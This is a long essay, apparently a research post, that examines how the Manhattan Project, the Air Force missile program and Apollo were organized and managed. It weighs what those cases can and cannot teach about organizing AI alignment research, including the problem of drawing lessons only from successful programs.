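# How the Manhattan Project, Polaris and Apollo were managed, and what that implies for AI alignment research

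## The claim that good organization made crash programs succeed

A crash program is a project that gets exceptional money, priority and authority to reach a stated goal by a deadline. The United States ran three famous ones. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Polaris, which the Navy began in the 1950s, produced a ballistic missile that a submerged submarine could fire at a target more than a thousand miles away. Apollo put astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal of a landing before the end of the decade.

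These programs were risky. According to Sapolsky's *The Polaris System Development* (1972), many people thought the Polaris goal was unachievable when its backers first proposed it. Robert Gilruth, who led NASA's human spaceflight group, told Kennedy before the announcement that he wasn't sure a Moon landing was possible. He recalled the conversation in NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), the record of a workshop with Apollo's managers.

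The popular explanation for these programs' success is good organization. The historian Stephen Johnson recounts in *The Secret of Apollo* that Congress held hearings to uncover NASA's managerial secrets, and that European governments and firms went into space projects largely to learn them. Roger Launius, then NASA's chief historian, called Apollo "a triumph of management" in his foreword to the workshop record, citing an approach that centralized authority over everything from design and procurement to spare parts and training. The claim persists in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots*, which holds that structure and governance often decide whether a large scientific initiative succeeds or stagnates, though it concedes that evidence on such initiatives is limited.

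Accounts of this kind usually credit four features: a leader with real authority, systems engineering, configuration control, and the best people gathered in a few places.

### The four features

A leader with authority can settle a dispute inside the program without asking permission. If the rocket team and the spacecraft team both want the same hundred kilograms of weight, work on both sides waits until somebody decides which team gets it. The leader usually acts through a program office, an organization with authority over one program's budget, schedule and technical decisions.

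Systems engineering is the work of making separately built parts function together. It covers what each part must do, how engineers test the assembled machine, and above all the interfaces, where two parts, or the organizations that build them, must fit together. Some interface failures are simple mistakes, as when German and Italian teams first joined their portions of the European rocket Europa and the connecting rings had different diameters. Others are harder to foresee. During the Second World War, the physicist Ivan Getting noticed that noise in the signals made a radar and a gun director (the device that aims the gun) behave differently together than apart. He concluded that whoever specified one unit had to take full account of the other, and he created a separate role, the system integrator, for a party that neither manufactured nor used the equipment.

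Configuration control is the rule that nobody may change an approved design until a board has reviewed how the change would affect the other parts, the cost and the schedule. For example, a bigger electrical connector might work better but press against a fuel line that another company is responsible for, and the board should catch the conflict before anything is built. Air Force missile programs developed the procedure after a run of flight failures. Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation, 1945–1965*, writes that its importance surprised him, and that virtually any development project needs something like it.

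Concentrated talent means that specialists who depend on one another work in the same place and can talk without going through official channels. The standard example is Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bombs, where the director, Robert Oppenheimer, won the scientists some freedom to speak openly inside an otherwise secretive project. But ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so past a certain size people can't keep track of everyone else's work just by talking. Large programs therefore need written interface documents and change boards even when the people are excellent.

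The need for speed also led managers to use concurrency, parallel approaches and PERT. Concurrency means doing research, design, testing and production at the same time instead of one after another. Between the wars, a company would build a prototype for the Army Air Corps to test, then build an improved one, and production started only after the Air Corps had tested that one too. Overlapping these steps saves time but risks building the wrong thing. Parallel approaches means pursuing several solutions to one problem because nobody can yet tell which will work. The Manhattan Project developed two bomb designs and three ways of making the nuclear material for them. PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, is a scheduling method that uses a network of tasks with uncertain durations to estimate how long a project will take.

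### Systems management and the four groups behind it

Systems engineering is a technical task, and systems management is a way of running the organization that does it. A program can do plenty of systems engineering and still be badly managed. Johnson defines systems management as a set of organizational structures and processes for rapidly producing a "novel but dependable" piece of technology within a predictable budget. He chose each term to represent a group that fought over how to run Cold War weapons programs.

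| Group | What it wanted | Techniques it favored |
|---|---|---|
| Military officers | Speed | Concurrency, control rooms |
| Scientists | Novelty | Mathematical analysis of present and future weapons |
| Engineers | Dependability | Systems engineering, control of design changes |
| Managers | Predictable cost | Approval phase by phase, PERT |

Several of these techniques conflict. For example, concurrency starts production early to save time, while phase-by-phase approval withholds money for the next stage until the current one looks sound. In the early 1950s officers and scientists had more influence, and speed and novelty took priority. By 1959 the missiles cost far more than anyone had predicted and often blew up, Congress was asking questions, and engineers and managers had gained influence. Johnson concludes that their remedies made the missiles more reliable and left the cost "high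 but predictable".

So systems management is a set of compromises that particular people reached about particular machines. Johnson thinks modern managers should work out which elements suit their circumstances and discard or replace the rest. He also says the whole package works reasonably well in aerospace and computing but less well elsewhere, which is a major caveat for anyone who hopes to apply it in a new field.

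### Research and development

In 1962 an Air Force colonel, Norair Lulejian, asked a management conference whether one could "plan and actually schedule inventions". He believed it was possible in most instances, at a high price. Whether he was right depends a good deal on whether the invention is a matter of research or of development.

Johnson describes research and development as needing nearly opposite kinds of organization. In research, nobody knows whether or how something can be done, while development makes a known principle work in a real product. Good research generally comes from very able people who have money and facilities, choose their own goals and organize themselves as they go. Development needs one specific goal that the whole team accepts, and often a strong manager who keeps tight control. It also costs far more than research, so mistakes are expensive and planning is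 worthwhile.

Apollo was mostly development rather than research, though development can be extremely hard. At the NASA workshop, the moderator asked Max Faget, who headed engineering at the Houston center, whether engineers in 1961 had known how to do the job. "We knew what had to be done," Faget replied, although nobody had yet addressed how to do it in ten years. They already had a sequence in mind: fly around the Moon, then orbit it, then land from orbit. Lambright, in *Managing America to the Moon*, also calls Apollo much more an engineering project than a scientific one, but stresses that it needed substantial advances in rocketry, heat-resistant materials and computers.

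The Federation of American Scientists makes a related distinction between a clear "what" and a clear "how". The Human Brain Project had a clear "what", which was to simulate an entire human brain on a computer. Critics said from the start that the necessary technology was far from ready. The project ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, having advanced neuroscience but not simulated a brain. The Human Genome Project also began without adequate technology, since existing methods of reading DNA could not scale to the task. Its leaders made better sequencing the first goal, and the project succeeded. A project can therefore succeed even if it starts without a method, but somebody has to find one, and appointing a strong manager does not guarantee that anyone will.

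### Why people compare alignment research with these programs

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones, so the problem may get harder while people are working on it. There may also be a deadline. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a fallback plan for a world without a global pause, in which the leading AI companies stop and use whatever lead they have over their rivals, perhaps two months or six, for alignment research before releasing a superintelligent system. The high stakes and short time invite comparison with Los Alamos, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) was an early proposal based on it. An opinion piece in the Las Vegas Review-Journal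 calls for a similar initiative for neglected approaches to alignment. The idea also appeals because no one seems to be in charge; Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* advertises for founders to take on critical problems "that no one owns". (A Manhattan Project to *build* superintelligence is a different proposal, and Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reports a warning against it from Schmidt and two co-authors.) But at least part of alignment is research in the strict sense. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit, still lists rigorous definitions of safety objectives, and maps of what is achievable at all, among the things it hopes to produce, whereas Apollo's engineers never had to work out what would count as landing on the Moon.

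### Why success stories are weak evidence

People study the Manhattan Project, Polaris and Apollo because they worked. That makes them a poor sample for finding out why they worked, since any feature all three share will look like a cause, even if failed programs had it too.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example from political science. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had repressed or co-opted organized labor, and many of the scholars concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to account for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the wider set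 of developing countries, the figure fell to 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Governments in slow-growing countries had repressed labor just as often. Geddes notes that so simple a test cannot refute the theory, but it does remove the original reason for believing it.

Crash programs invite the same mistake, perhaps in a worse form, because concentrating resources is a gamble. Suppose ten programs each stake everything on one design, with a one-in-five chance of triumph, while ten others spread their bets and reliably deliver something modest. On average, two of the programs that gambled will triumph and eight will fail, and few people will ever read about the failures. Someone who studied only the triumphs would recommend gambling. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), describing Jerker Denrell's work on this bias, says ambitious managers make the same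 mistake when they copy the risks that people at the top took, because they don't see the people who took those risks and never got promoted.

Some successful managers have also doubted this claim. Richard Kershner, who led the development of several major systems, opened an essay on his methods, *The Arcane Art of Research and Development Management*, by calling it a "questionable assumption" that his management had helped produce the successes.

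Even in a perfectly chosen sample, other things would vary along with management. Apollo cost about $24 billion, and some 400,000 people worked on it at its height. The president backed NASA's administrator, James Webb, in disputes, and rivalry with the Soviet Union kept Congress interested. Lambright reports that Webb regarded political support as the primary factor in success or failure, and concludes that occasions for an Apollo are "rare, perhaps singular". If Apollo's managers had been merely competent, the money and political backing might still have got them to the Moon, perhaps a few years late.

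Johnson argues that money alone cannot explain success, because plenty of other subsidized industries failed. That seems right, but it shows only that something besides money mattered. His better evidence is that early missiles failed 40 to 60 percent of the time, while launch vehicles derived from them now typically fail 5 to 10 percent of the time. He credits the improvement to the new organizational processes. This comparison has the advantage of staying within one family of rockets, but engineers also had decades of practice with them, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the improvement came from the processes.

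### What better evidence would look like

The most informative comparison would test two organizational structures on the same problem, with the science and the stakes roughly fixed. A reorganization partway through a program comes close. In 1944, Los Alamos managers replaced loose, university-style departments with divisions organized around the bomb. But the work was changing at the same time, so the effect of the new structure is hard to isolate.

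Similar programs that lacked the structure also help test the claim. On July 3, 1969, less than three weeks before the Moon landing, Europe's Europa rocket failed for the fourth time in a row. The organization running it could neither award contracts nor direct the technical work. The failures fit the claim, but Europa and Apollo differed in more than organization. Johnson also notes that Europa began as a discarded British missile that needed a new use, and that it had nothing like Apollo's presidential mandate.

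For alignment, the most relevant test is how well the structure works when planners apply it to an open scientific question, such as the cause of a disease. If the four features help only once the principle is known, they should help little there. Later use of Apollo's methods provides little evidence on this. Webb believed that these management methods would be Apollo's lasting contribution, but William David Compton's NASA history, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, records that nobody applied them to an undertaking of comparable size in the 18 years after the first landing.

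That leaves only a handful of cases, so the result depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) compared rules for selecting cases and found that the best rule came almost a hundred times closer to the true effect than the worst. Even good rules worked reliably only under certain conditions, including that the suspected cause had a strong influence relative to chance and other factors. A few well-chosen programs could therefore reveal a large effect of organization but would probably miss a small one.

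## The Manhattan Project under Leslie Groves

The American effort to build an atomic bomb changed management partway through, which allows a partial comparison that most success stories don't. Committees ran the work from 1939 to 1941, and it went slowly. The Army took over in the summer of 1942 and that September gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. The first bomb exploded less than three years later.

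### From the Uranium Committee to the Army

President Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him by letter that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The government's first funding, in February 1940, was $6,000. The scientists found the pace too leisurely, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Department of Energy's official history. University laboratories did most of the work, largely with money from private foundations. Early in 1941 Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, began campaigning for a faster program. One of his allies warned Vannevar Bush, who coordinated the government's war research, that the committee was moving too slowly.

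But the committee also had little reason to hurry, because nobody had good evidence that a bomb would work. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The promising form, uranium-235, makes up about 0.7 percent, and without purified samples physicists couldn't test whether it would explode. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, who led the chain-reaction experiments, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb." The National Academy of Sciences reported on the program in May 1941 and again on July 11, but neither report gave Bush grounds to expect a weapon soon.

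A few days after the second report, Bush received a draft report from a British committee codenamed MAUD. It estimated that about ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, and that a bomb could be ready in roughly two years. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt in October, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account, records that James Conant, Bush's deputy, described a new policy of all-out effort at a meeting on December 18, 1941. By the spring of 1942, according to Gosling, the program had gone from "too little money and no deadlines" to plenty of money and too little time.

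All of this happened before Groves arrived. The new physics, the war, the money and the fear of a German bomb would probably have sped up the work under almost any management, so we can learn little about organization by comparing 1940 with 1943.

A narrower and more useful comparison is between Groves and his predecessor, Colonel James Marshall, who ran the Army's side of the project for about three months in 1942, with the same war and the same physics. The scientists wanted to buy a production site in Tennessee immediately, but Marshall put it off until he had studied the site further, and nobody had the power to settle disagreements between the scientists and the Army. Groves took over on September 17. Within two days he had moved to acquire the site and secured a higher priority for the project's materials. Little else can have changed in that time, so this is good evidence that a leader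 with authority, and the temperament to use it, can end a deadlock. But these decisions were about land and supplies, so they do not show whether such a leader can make a discovery arrive sooner.

### What Groves controlled

Groves answered to a small Military Policy Committee. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and an admiral and a general represented the Navy and the Army. The committee's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) describes Groves as "in executive charge of the work". Each member could speak for a whole service or agency, so decisions didn't have to go through several separate hierarchies before anyone could act on them.

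Groves's power over supplies came from the wartime priority system, which determined whose orders for scarce materials a factory filled first. According to the Department of Energy's account of the Oak Ridge site, Groves visited Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, with a letter already written for Nelson to sign. When Nelson resisted, Groves threatened to go to Roosevelt, and Nelson signed. *Priorities Program*, a volume of the Army's internal history of the project, reports that the project's overall rating stayed below AAA, the highest, at least until the summer of 1944, so as not to attract attention, though popular versions of the story end with the project holding AAA. The project could, however, assign AAA to individual orders when it had good reason. That was probably all Groves needed, since it let him put whichever part was holding up the work ahead of other orders.

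In December 1942 the committee asked Roosevelt to let the Army's Chief of Engineers sign contracts worth more than the money on hand, and to have the government cover the contractors' losses. No company could have priced the risks, which the committee warned included a very slight chance that plutonium production would destroy all life over a large area. The chemical company DuPont agreed to build the plutonium plants on terms like these. It charged its costs plus one dollar because it had been accused of profiteering in the First World War. Other companies built and ran the uranium plants.

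Groves delegated a good deal to these companies. DuPont insisted on taking full charge of the plutonium project at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site, and Groves happily agreed. The scientists in Chicago who had invented the process complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary. But when the two groups disagreed about how to cool the big reactors, the scientists won. In February 1943 Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's coordinator, reluctantly concluded that their water-cooled design was better than DuPont's helium-cooled one.

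Groves did not know about everything, either. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, decided to build the first experimental reactor under the stands of a university stadium in a crowded city, without telling Groves or the scientists' executive committee. They found out in November 1942, when work was under way, and Groves spent several days making sure the risk was small. The reactor produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on December 2.

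Secrecy gave Groves a freedom that few public managers have had, and it let him change methods quickly. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would ruin the project's secrecy, so Congress didn't examine it, and officials rebuffed members who asked questions. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) points out that the cost grew from Bush's estimate of $400 million to about $2 billion without a public fight. But secrecy also let the project's purpose change with very little scrutiny. Wellerstein describes how the project began as a way to deter a German bomb and ended as a plan to use bombs against Japan. When a group of Chicago scientists tried to open a discussion of that change, the people in charge never took their proposals seriously.

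### Los Alamos and the limits of compartmentalization

Groves ran most of the project on compartmentalization, the rule that each person learns only what their own task requires. Many workers found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. The rule can work in a factory, where each job is already specified, but it works much worse in research, because scientists often can't tell in advance whose results they will need.

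Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, was among those who proposed getting around the problem by gathering the bomb designers in one isolated laboratory, keeping outsiders away, and letting the scientists inside talk freely. Groves accepted the idea, chose Oppenheimer as director despite his lack of administrative experience, and bought a boys' school on a remote mesa at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

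Groves wanted a military laboratory with scientists serving as officers. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists Oppenheimer badly wanted to recruit, objected that a military environment was wrong for research. Conant and Groves then promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. Bacher joined on the condition that he would resign if the Army took over, which it never did. Rabi did not join but became a consultant. Groves's authority had worked on the War Production Board, but he had to bargain with the scientists because they could turn the job down.

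Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 traveling the country to recruit. Recruits came from Princeton, Chicago, Stanford, MIT and other universities, and brought a cyclotron and other particle accelerators. After an outside review, the laboratory was organized into four divisions, for theory, experimental physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and ordnance. A group of advisers helped Oppenheimer keep track of the laboratory's work as a whole, and a second body, made up of group leaders, passed news between the divisions.

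The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium for all its scientific staff. At such a meeting, one speaker can inform hundreds of people who could never all talk in pairs. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that the scientists valued the colloquium for showing how each person's specialty fitted into the rest. Groves tolerated it, mainly because he thought it was good for morale.

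It's hard to say how much the open discussion contributed, because most of the testimony comes from people who were proud of the place and knew the project had succeeded. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, remembered that nobody else there came close to Oppenheimer in knowledge, so a different director might have got less out of the same meetings. Free discussion presumably also made spying easier for Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who arrived with the British contingent and had been passing nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union since 1942.

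### Building before the research was done

On October 5, 1942, less than three weeks after taking over, Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for one bomb. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent, but they said within a factor of ten. If they estimated a hundred pounds, the true figure could be anything from ten pounds to a thousand. In his memoirs, which Lenfle quotes, Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for somewhere between ten and a thousand guests. For a given rate of bomb production, the largest factory he might need was a hundred times the size of the smallest.

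Estimates of how much fissile material a bomb would need kept rising. In June 1942 the planners expected it to need 5 to 10 kilograms. By December they expected 15 to 25, and in July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would take three times as much as earlier estimates had indicated. Groves responded by doubling the size of one of the uranium plants.

Groves went ahead without better numbers, and during the same October visit he gave the scientists a week to settle on a reactor design. According to Gosling, he told them that even wrong decisions were better than none, and that if no design stood out they should pursue more than one, because time was worth more than money. Their compromise included a large helium-cooled reactor, which DuPont abandoned about five months later.

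The next month he and the committee skipped the pilot plants. A chemical company would normally build a small trial plant and fix what went wrong before building at full size. Groves went straight to full size on three processes at once, a more extreme version of the concurrency that the Air Force later adopted as policy. The minutes of the Military Policy Committee (1942) for December 10 record Groves arranging construction of a 4,600-unit plant for gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium by pushing it as a gas through a porous barrier that the lighter atoms cross slightly faster. The barrier needed millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch and had to resist corrosion. Nobody knew how to make one, and nobody had succeeded a year later, when the plant was under construction.

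Haste caused more obvious problems at the electromagnetic plant. The plant used huge magnets to bend streams of uranium atoms so that the lighter ones landed in a separate collector. In January 1943 Groves stunned the contractors by demanding that the first oval of 96 tanks, known as a racetrack, be running by July 1, although the tank design was still changing. When it started that autumn, the tanks leaked, the magnets pulled them out of line, and dirt in the cooling oil shorted the coils. Groves shut it down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant might have caught many of these faults, but building one would also have taken months, so it is unclear whether skipping it lost time or saved it.

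In December 1942 the committee told Roosevelt there was an extremely small chance of regular bomb production before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. Groves held to this schedule and let almost everything else change. The first test came on July 16, 1945, so the forecast of the date was quite accurate, even though the cost and material estimates behind it were badly wrong.

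### Rivals that became stages

In May 1942 the program's leaders were considering four ways to make bomb material. Three separated uranium-235, using gaseous diffusion, magnets or a centrifuge. The fourth used a reactor to make plutonium, a new element that also seemed usable in a bomb. Conant warned that anyone who dropped some of the methods might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The leaders hoped to narrow the list to one or two within six months. By December they had dropped only the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and they told Roosevelt that it did not seem safe to drop any more.

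They turned out to be right to be cautious about picking a winner. In November 1942 a review committee under the MIT engineer Warren Lewis ranked gaseous diffusion first. It considered the electromagnetic method impractical at its existing capacity because a plant would need at least 22,000 cells to make a kilogram a day. Conant disagreed and pressed for a larger electromagnetic plant, because it could start producing before it was finished. By the spring of 1944 both methods were in trouble, since the electromagnetic racetracks yielded too little and the diffusion plant still had no adequate barrier.

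In late April 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Groves about another process, liquid thermal diffusion. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, was separating uranium this way, by heating and cooling it in tall columns. The Uranium Committee had looked at the method in 1940 and passed it over. Roosevelt had since ordered the Navy kept out of the bomb project, and Groves was out of date on Abelson's progress. The columns could enrich uranium only slightly, but Oppenheimer saw that the product would still be useful as raw material for the racetracks. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to bring 2,142 of Abelson's columns into operation, compared with 100 in the Navy's own plant.

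By the spring of 1945, uranium passed through all three rival enrichment processes in sequence, first thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant. The electromagnetic plant could process only so much uranium in a day, so doubling the share of uranium-235 in its feed would roughly double its output.

Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel approaches missed this possibility because they assumed a manager would eventually choose one solution and discard the rest. He adds that the plants could be linked only because they all produced enriched uranium and each could take another's output as its input. Two competing designs for a reactor core could not have been combined this way.

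He also thinks that somebody had to be in charge of the whole effort for this to work, and the case for central authority seems strong here. A laboratory competing to build the winning process has little reason to suggest that its process become the first stage of a competitor's. Lawrence, for instance, responded to the crisis of 1944 by lobbying for more racetracks. Turning the competing processes into a sequence took people who could see all the routes and had the power to move money between them.

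### The arithmetic of parallel approaches

Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, later tried to explain when such duplication makes sense. In 1958 Burton Klein and William Meckling contrasted two imaginary managers. Mr. Optimizer tries to work out the best design at the start and commits to it. Mr. Skeptic thinks the early estimates are too unreliable for that, so he commits money in stages and keeps his options open until he has learned more. Klein and Meckling favored Mr. Skeptic for research and development.

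*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that running several routes at once makes most sense when the technical advance is large, when nobody can tell which route is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Nelson uses the atomic bomb as an example. He also stresses that time pressure strengthens the case for parallel work, since a manager who has time to wait should do more background research first.

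Pursuing several routes at once raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose each route has a 40 percent chance of success and the routes are independent, so one route's failure doesn't change the others' chances. The chance that all *n* routes fail is 0.6ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. That is 78 percent for three routes and 87 percent for four.

Now suppose that every route depends on the same assumption, which has a 60 percent chance of being true. If each route works two times in three when the assumption holds and never when it doesn't, its overall chance of success is still 40 percent. But the chance that at least one of n routes succeeds is now 0.6 × (1 − (1/3)ⁿ), which stays below 60 percent however many routes the manager funds.

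| Routes | Chance of success if independent | Chance of success with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 53% |
| 3 | 78% | 58% |
| 4 | 87% | 59% |

The gain from each added route shrinks in both columns, which fits RAND's finding that routes beyond the third or fourth added little. How many routes to fund depends on the value of success. If success is worth fifteen times the cost of one route, another route is worth funding when it raises the chance of success by at least 6.7 percentage points. By that rule, a manager should fund four routes if they are independent, but only two if they share the doubtful assumption. In the second case, money for more routes would be better spent on testing the assumption.

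Speed also adds to the cost. A manager with more time could try three independent routes one after another and stop at the first success. The chance of success would be the same 78 percent, but on average the manager would pay for just under two routes instead of three. Groves paid for all his routes at once because he believed Germany might build a bomb first.

The Manhattan Project was in a good position to use this method, because its most important shared assumption was fairly safe. Every way of separating uranium depended on uranium-235 being able to explode, and the committee reported in December 1942 that competent physicists put the probability of this at 95 percent or better. The assumption behind the plutonium plants was less safe. They all depended on having a bomb that could use plutonium, and in 1944 Los Alamos found that the preferred design, a gun that fired one piece into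 another, could not. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, a backup design studied by a small group, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium inward.

The project departed from Nelson's advice in one respect. He wanted managers to run many cheap trials early and drop most before the expensive stage, but Groves took three processes into full-scale construction and added a fourth. Ordinary development programs could rarely justify that, so Nelson's advice is the better guide for most of them.

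### Where the money went

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that nearly three-quarters of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945 went on plant construction rather than operations. Oak Ridge accounted for 63 percent of the total and Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, for 21 percent. Los Alamos accounted for 4 percent, and a separate research and development category for another 4 percent.

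The committee's estimates from December 1942 can be set beside the plant costs in Wellerstein's figures:

| Plant | Estimate, December 1942 | Plant cost by end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $150 million | $458 million |
| Plutonium (Hanford) | $100 million | $340 million |
| Electromagnetic | $10 million | $301 million |
| Heavy water | $20 million | $16 million |

The electromagnetic figure rose so steeply partly because the original estimate covered only a small plant that the planners already expected to enlarge. Heavy water, an alternative to graphite in the reactors, cost less than estimated, and the project hardly used it. The thermal diffusion plant is missing from the table because nobody had planned it in 1942. It was good value at about $16 million, less than 1 percent of the project's total.

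Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer similarly told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". In Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argues that physicists had worked out the essentials of the theory by the summer of 1942, and that reaching the project's well-defined goal then took mostly engineering and practical chemistry.

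This seems broadly right, but shares of spending are a poor measure of how hard the research was, because concrete and copper cost more than physicists. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote that many topics in Chicago's 1943 plutonium program were whole fields that scientists might have usefully studied for years. Work on implosion required the Los Alamos physicists to use hydrodynamics, which they knew much less well than nuclear physics. So the project contained a small and difficult research effort inside a very large construction program, and Groves managed the two differently. The builders had deadlines and frozen designs, while the scientists at Los Alamos had a civilian director, open discussion and several lines of work at once. Even the scientists had an advantage that much research lacks, because everyone knew what a successful bomb would do.

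### Whether project management lost this flexibility

Managers today often cite the Manhattan Project as the origin of project management. Lenfle and Loch argue in *Lost Roots* that the discipline has since abandoned what made the project work. Modern practice calls for a clear mission and design at the start, followed by phases that each end in an approval gate. The founding projects of the 1940s and 1950s began with goals beyond what anyone could do, and reached them by trying several approaches in parallel and repeatedly correcting course. Lenfle and Loch trace the change to the 1960s, when the Defense Department under Robert McNamara imposed tighter control, and NASA and the Project Management Institute helped make it the professional standard. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management*, they report that experienced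 project managers react with distaste when they hear how the bomb was built.

The first part of the thesis holds up well. A method that requires a clear specification at the start would have been little help to Groves in October 1942, when the specification was uncertain by a factor of ten.

Groves also exercised plenty of control, which complicates the thesis. When Lawrence proposed improvements to the electromagnetic plant in July 1944, participants at the meeting ruled out any change to the completed racetracks because there wasn't time. The early projects also differed from one another. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) found that the managers of Polaris concentrated on controlling the design process, while those of the Manhattan Project explored different solutions simultaneously. If so, project management had a tradition of control from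 early on, and later managers chose between that and parallel exploration.

McNamara also doesn't fully explain the Air Force's loss of flexibility. Engineers and managers had already gained influence over its missile programs when he became secretary of defense in 1961. The Air Force also got more reliable missiles in exchange for that flexibility. Once a program has found a workable design, it no longer meets Nelson's conditions, so dropping the parallel routes at that point may be good judgment rather than forgetfulness.

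Groves's flexibility also depended on circumstances that no management method can supply. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through August 1945 at about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, less than a third of what the country spent on tanks during the war, so duplication was affordable. Congress didn't know about the plants, so it could not object to them. Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, concede that some of the early successes may not be repeatable with the same methods, because huge projects then served national priorities and had fewer competing interests to satisfy. But they maintain that some of the old techniques would still improve large projects today.

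## The Air Force missile program and the origin of configuration control

In 1954 the Air Force put Bernard Schriever, a newly promoted brigadier general, in charge of building an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a hydrogen bomb to the Soviet Union. Schriever (1957), in *The USAF Ballistic Missile Program*, called the effort the largest military development program the country had undertaken in peacetime. Like Groves, Schriever got special authority and began building before anyone had settled the design. His missiles failed so often that his organization had to develop a stricter way to handle design changes, which became configuration control.

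### Fly before you buy

The Air Force's ordinary development system was meant for aircraft. The prewar Army Air Corps tested prototypes before starting production, a practice later called "fly before you buy". This was slow, but engineers who found a fault had only one or two aircraft to fix. During the Second World War, factories sent new planes to combat units and test pilots at the same time. Both groups kept finding faults, and the Army had to ground planes already delivered.

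By the early 1950s each major aircraft had a project office with two heads, one from the research command and one from the purchasing and supply command. The research officer led until the Air Force decided to produce the plane in quantity, and then the supply officer took over. Neither could overrule the other, so any dispute they couldn't settle went up two separate hierarchies. The system could still produce good results. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964), the first B-52 bomber arrived at its base with all its equipment, and every item worked.

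Missiles fit this system badly. A prototype aircraft can make hundreds of test flights, but a missile flies only once. Johnson points out that the Air Force therefore needed a full production line just for testing.

### Schriever and Ramo-Wooldridge

In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann recommended building the missile as fast as technology would allow, under a new agency modeled partly on the Manhattan Project. The Air Force made the missile, called Atlas, its top research priority in May. In August Schriever took command of the new Western Development Division, housed in a formerly vacant church building near the Los Angeles airport.

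Schriever decided that the Manhattan Project was only a limited guide, because a missile combined more kinds of immature technology than the bomb had. His main decision was who should direct the technical work. The usual choice was a prime contractor, one company that designs the whole weapon and hires others to supply parts. Convair, an aircraft company in San Diego, had worked on Atlas since 1946 and expected the job. But Schriever thought Convair was weak in electronics and guidance, and was keeping that work for itself anyway. He gave each major subsystem to a separate company, left Convair with the airframe and final assembly, and hired a small firm called Ramo-Wooldridge to do the systems engineering. Two former managers at Hughes Aircraft, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, had founded it the year before.

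Ramo-Wooldridge could issue binding technical instructions to companies many times its size. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the firm had not pressed for more than an advisory role, and that Schriever decided it needed authority over the contractors.

The nose cone is a good example of what a technical director can contribute. Convair's design would have become so hot on re-entry that engineers could not test it in a laboratory. Ramo-Wooldridge's studies showed that a blunt nose cone would stay cooler and weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. A lighter load needs a smaller rocket, so the missile's planned weight fell from 460,000 pounds to 240,000, and the number of engines from five to three. Butz, in *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering*, credits the theory behind the blunt shape to H. Julian Allen, a government aerodynamicist. Ramo-Wooldridge's contribution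 seems to have been working out what the shape meant for every other part of the missile.

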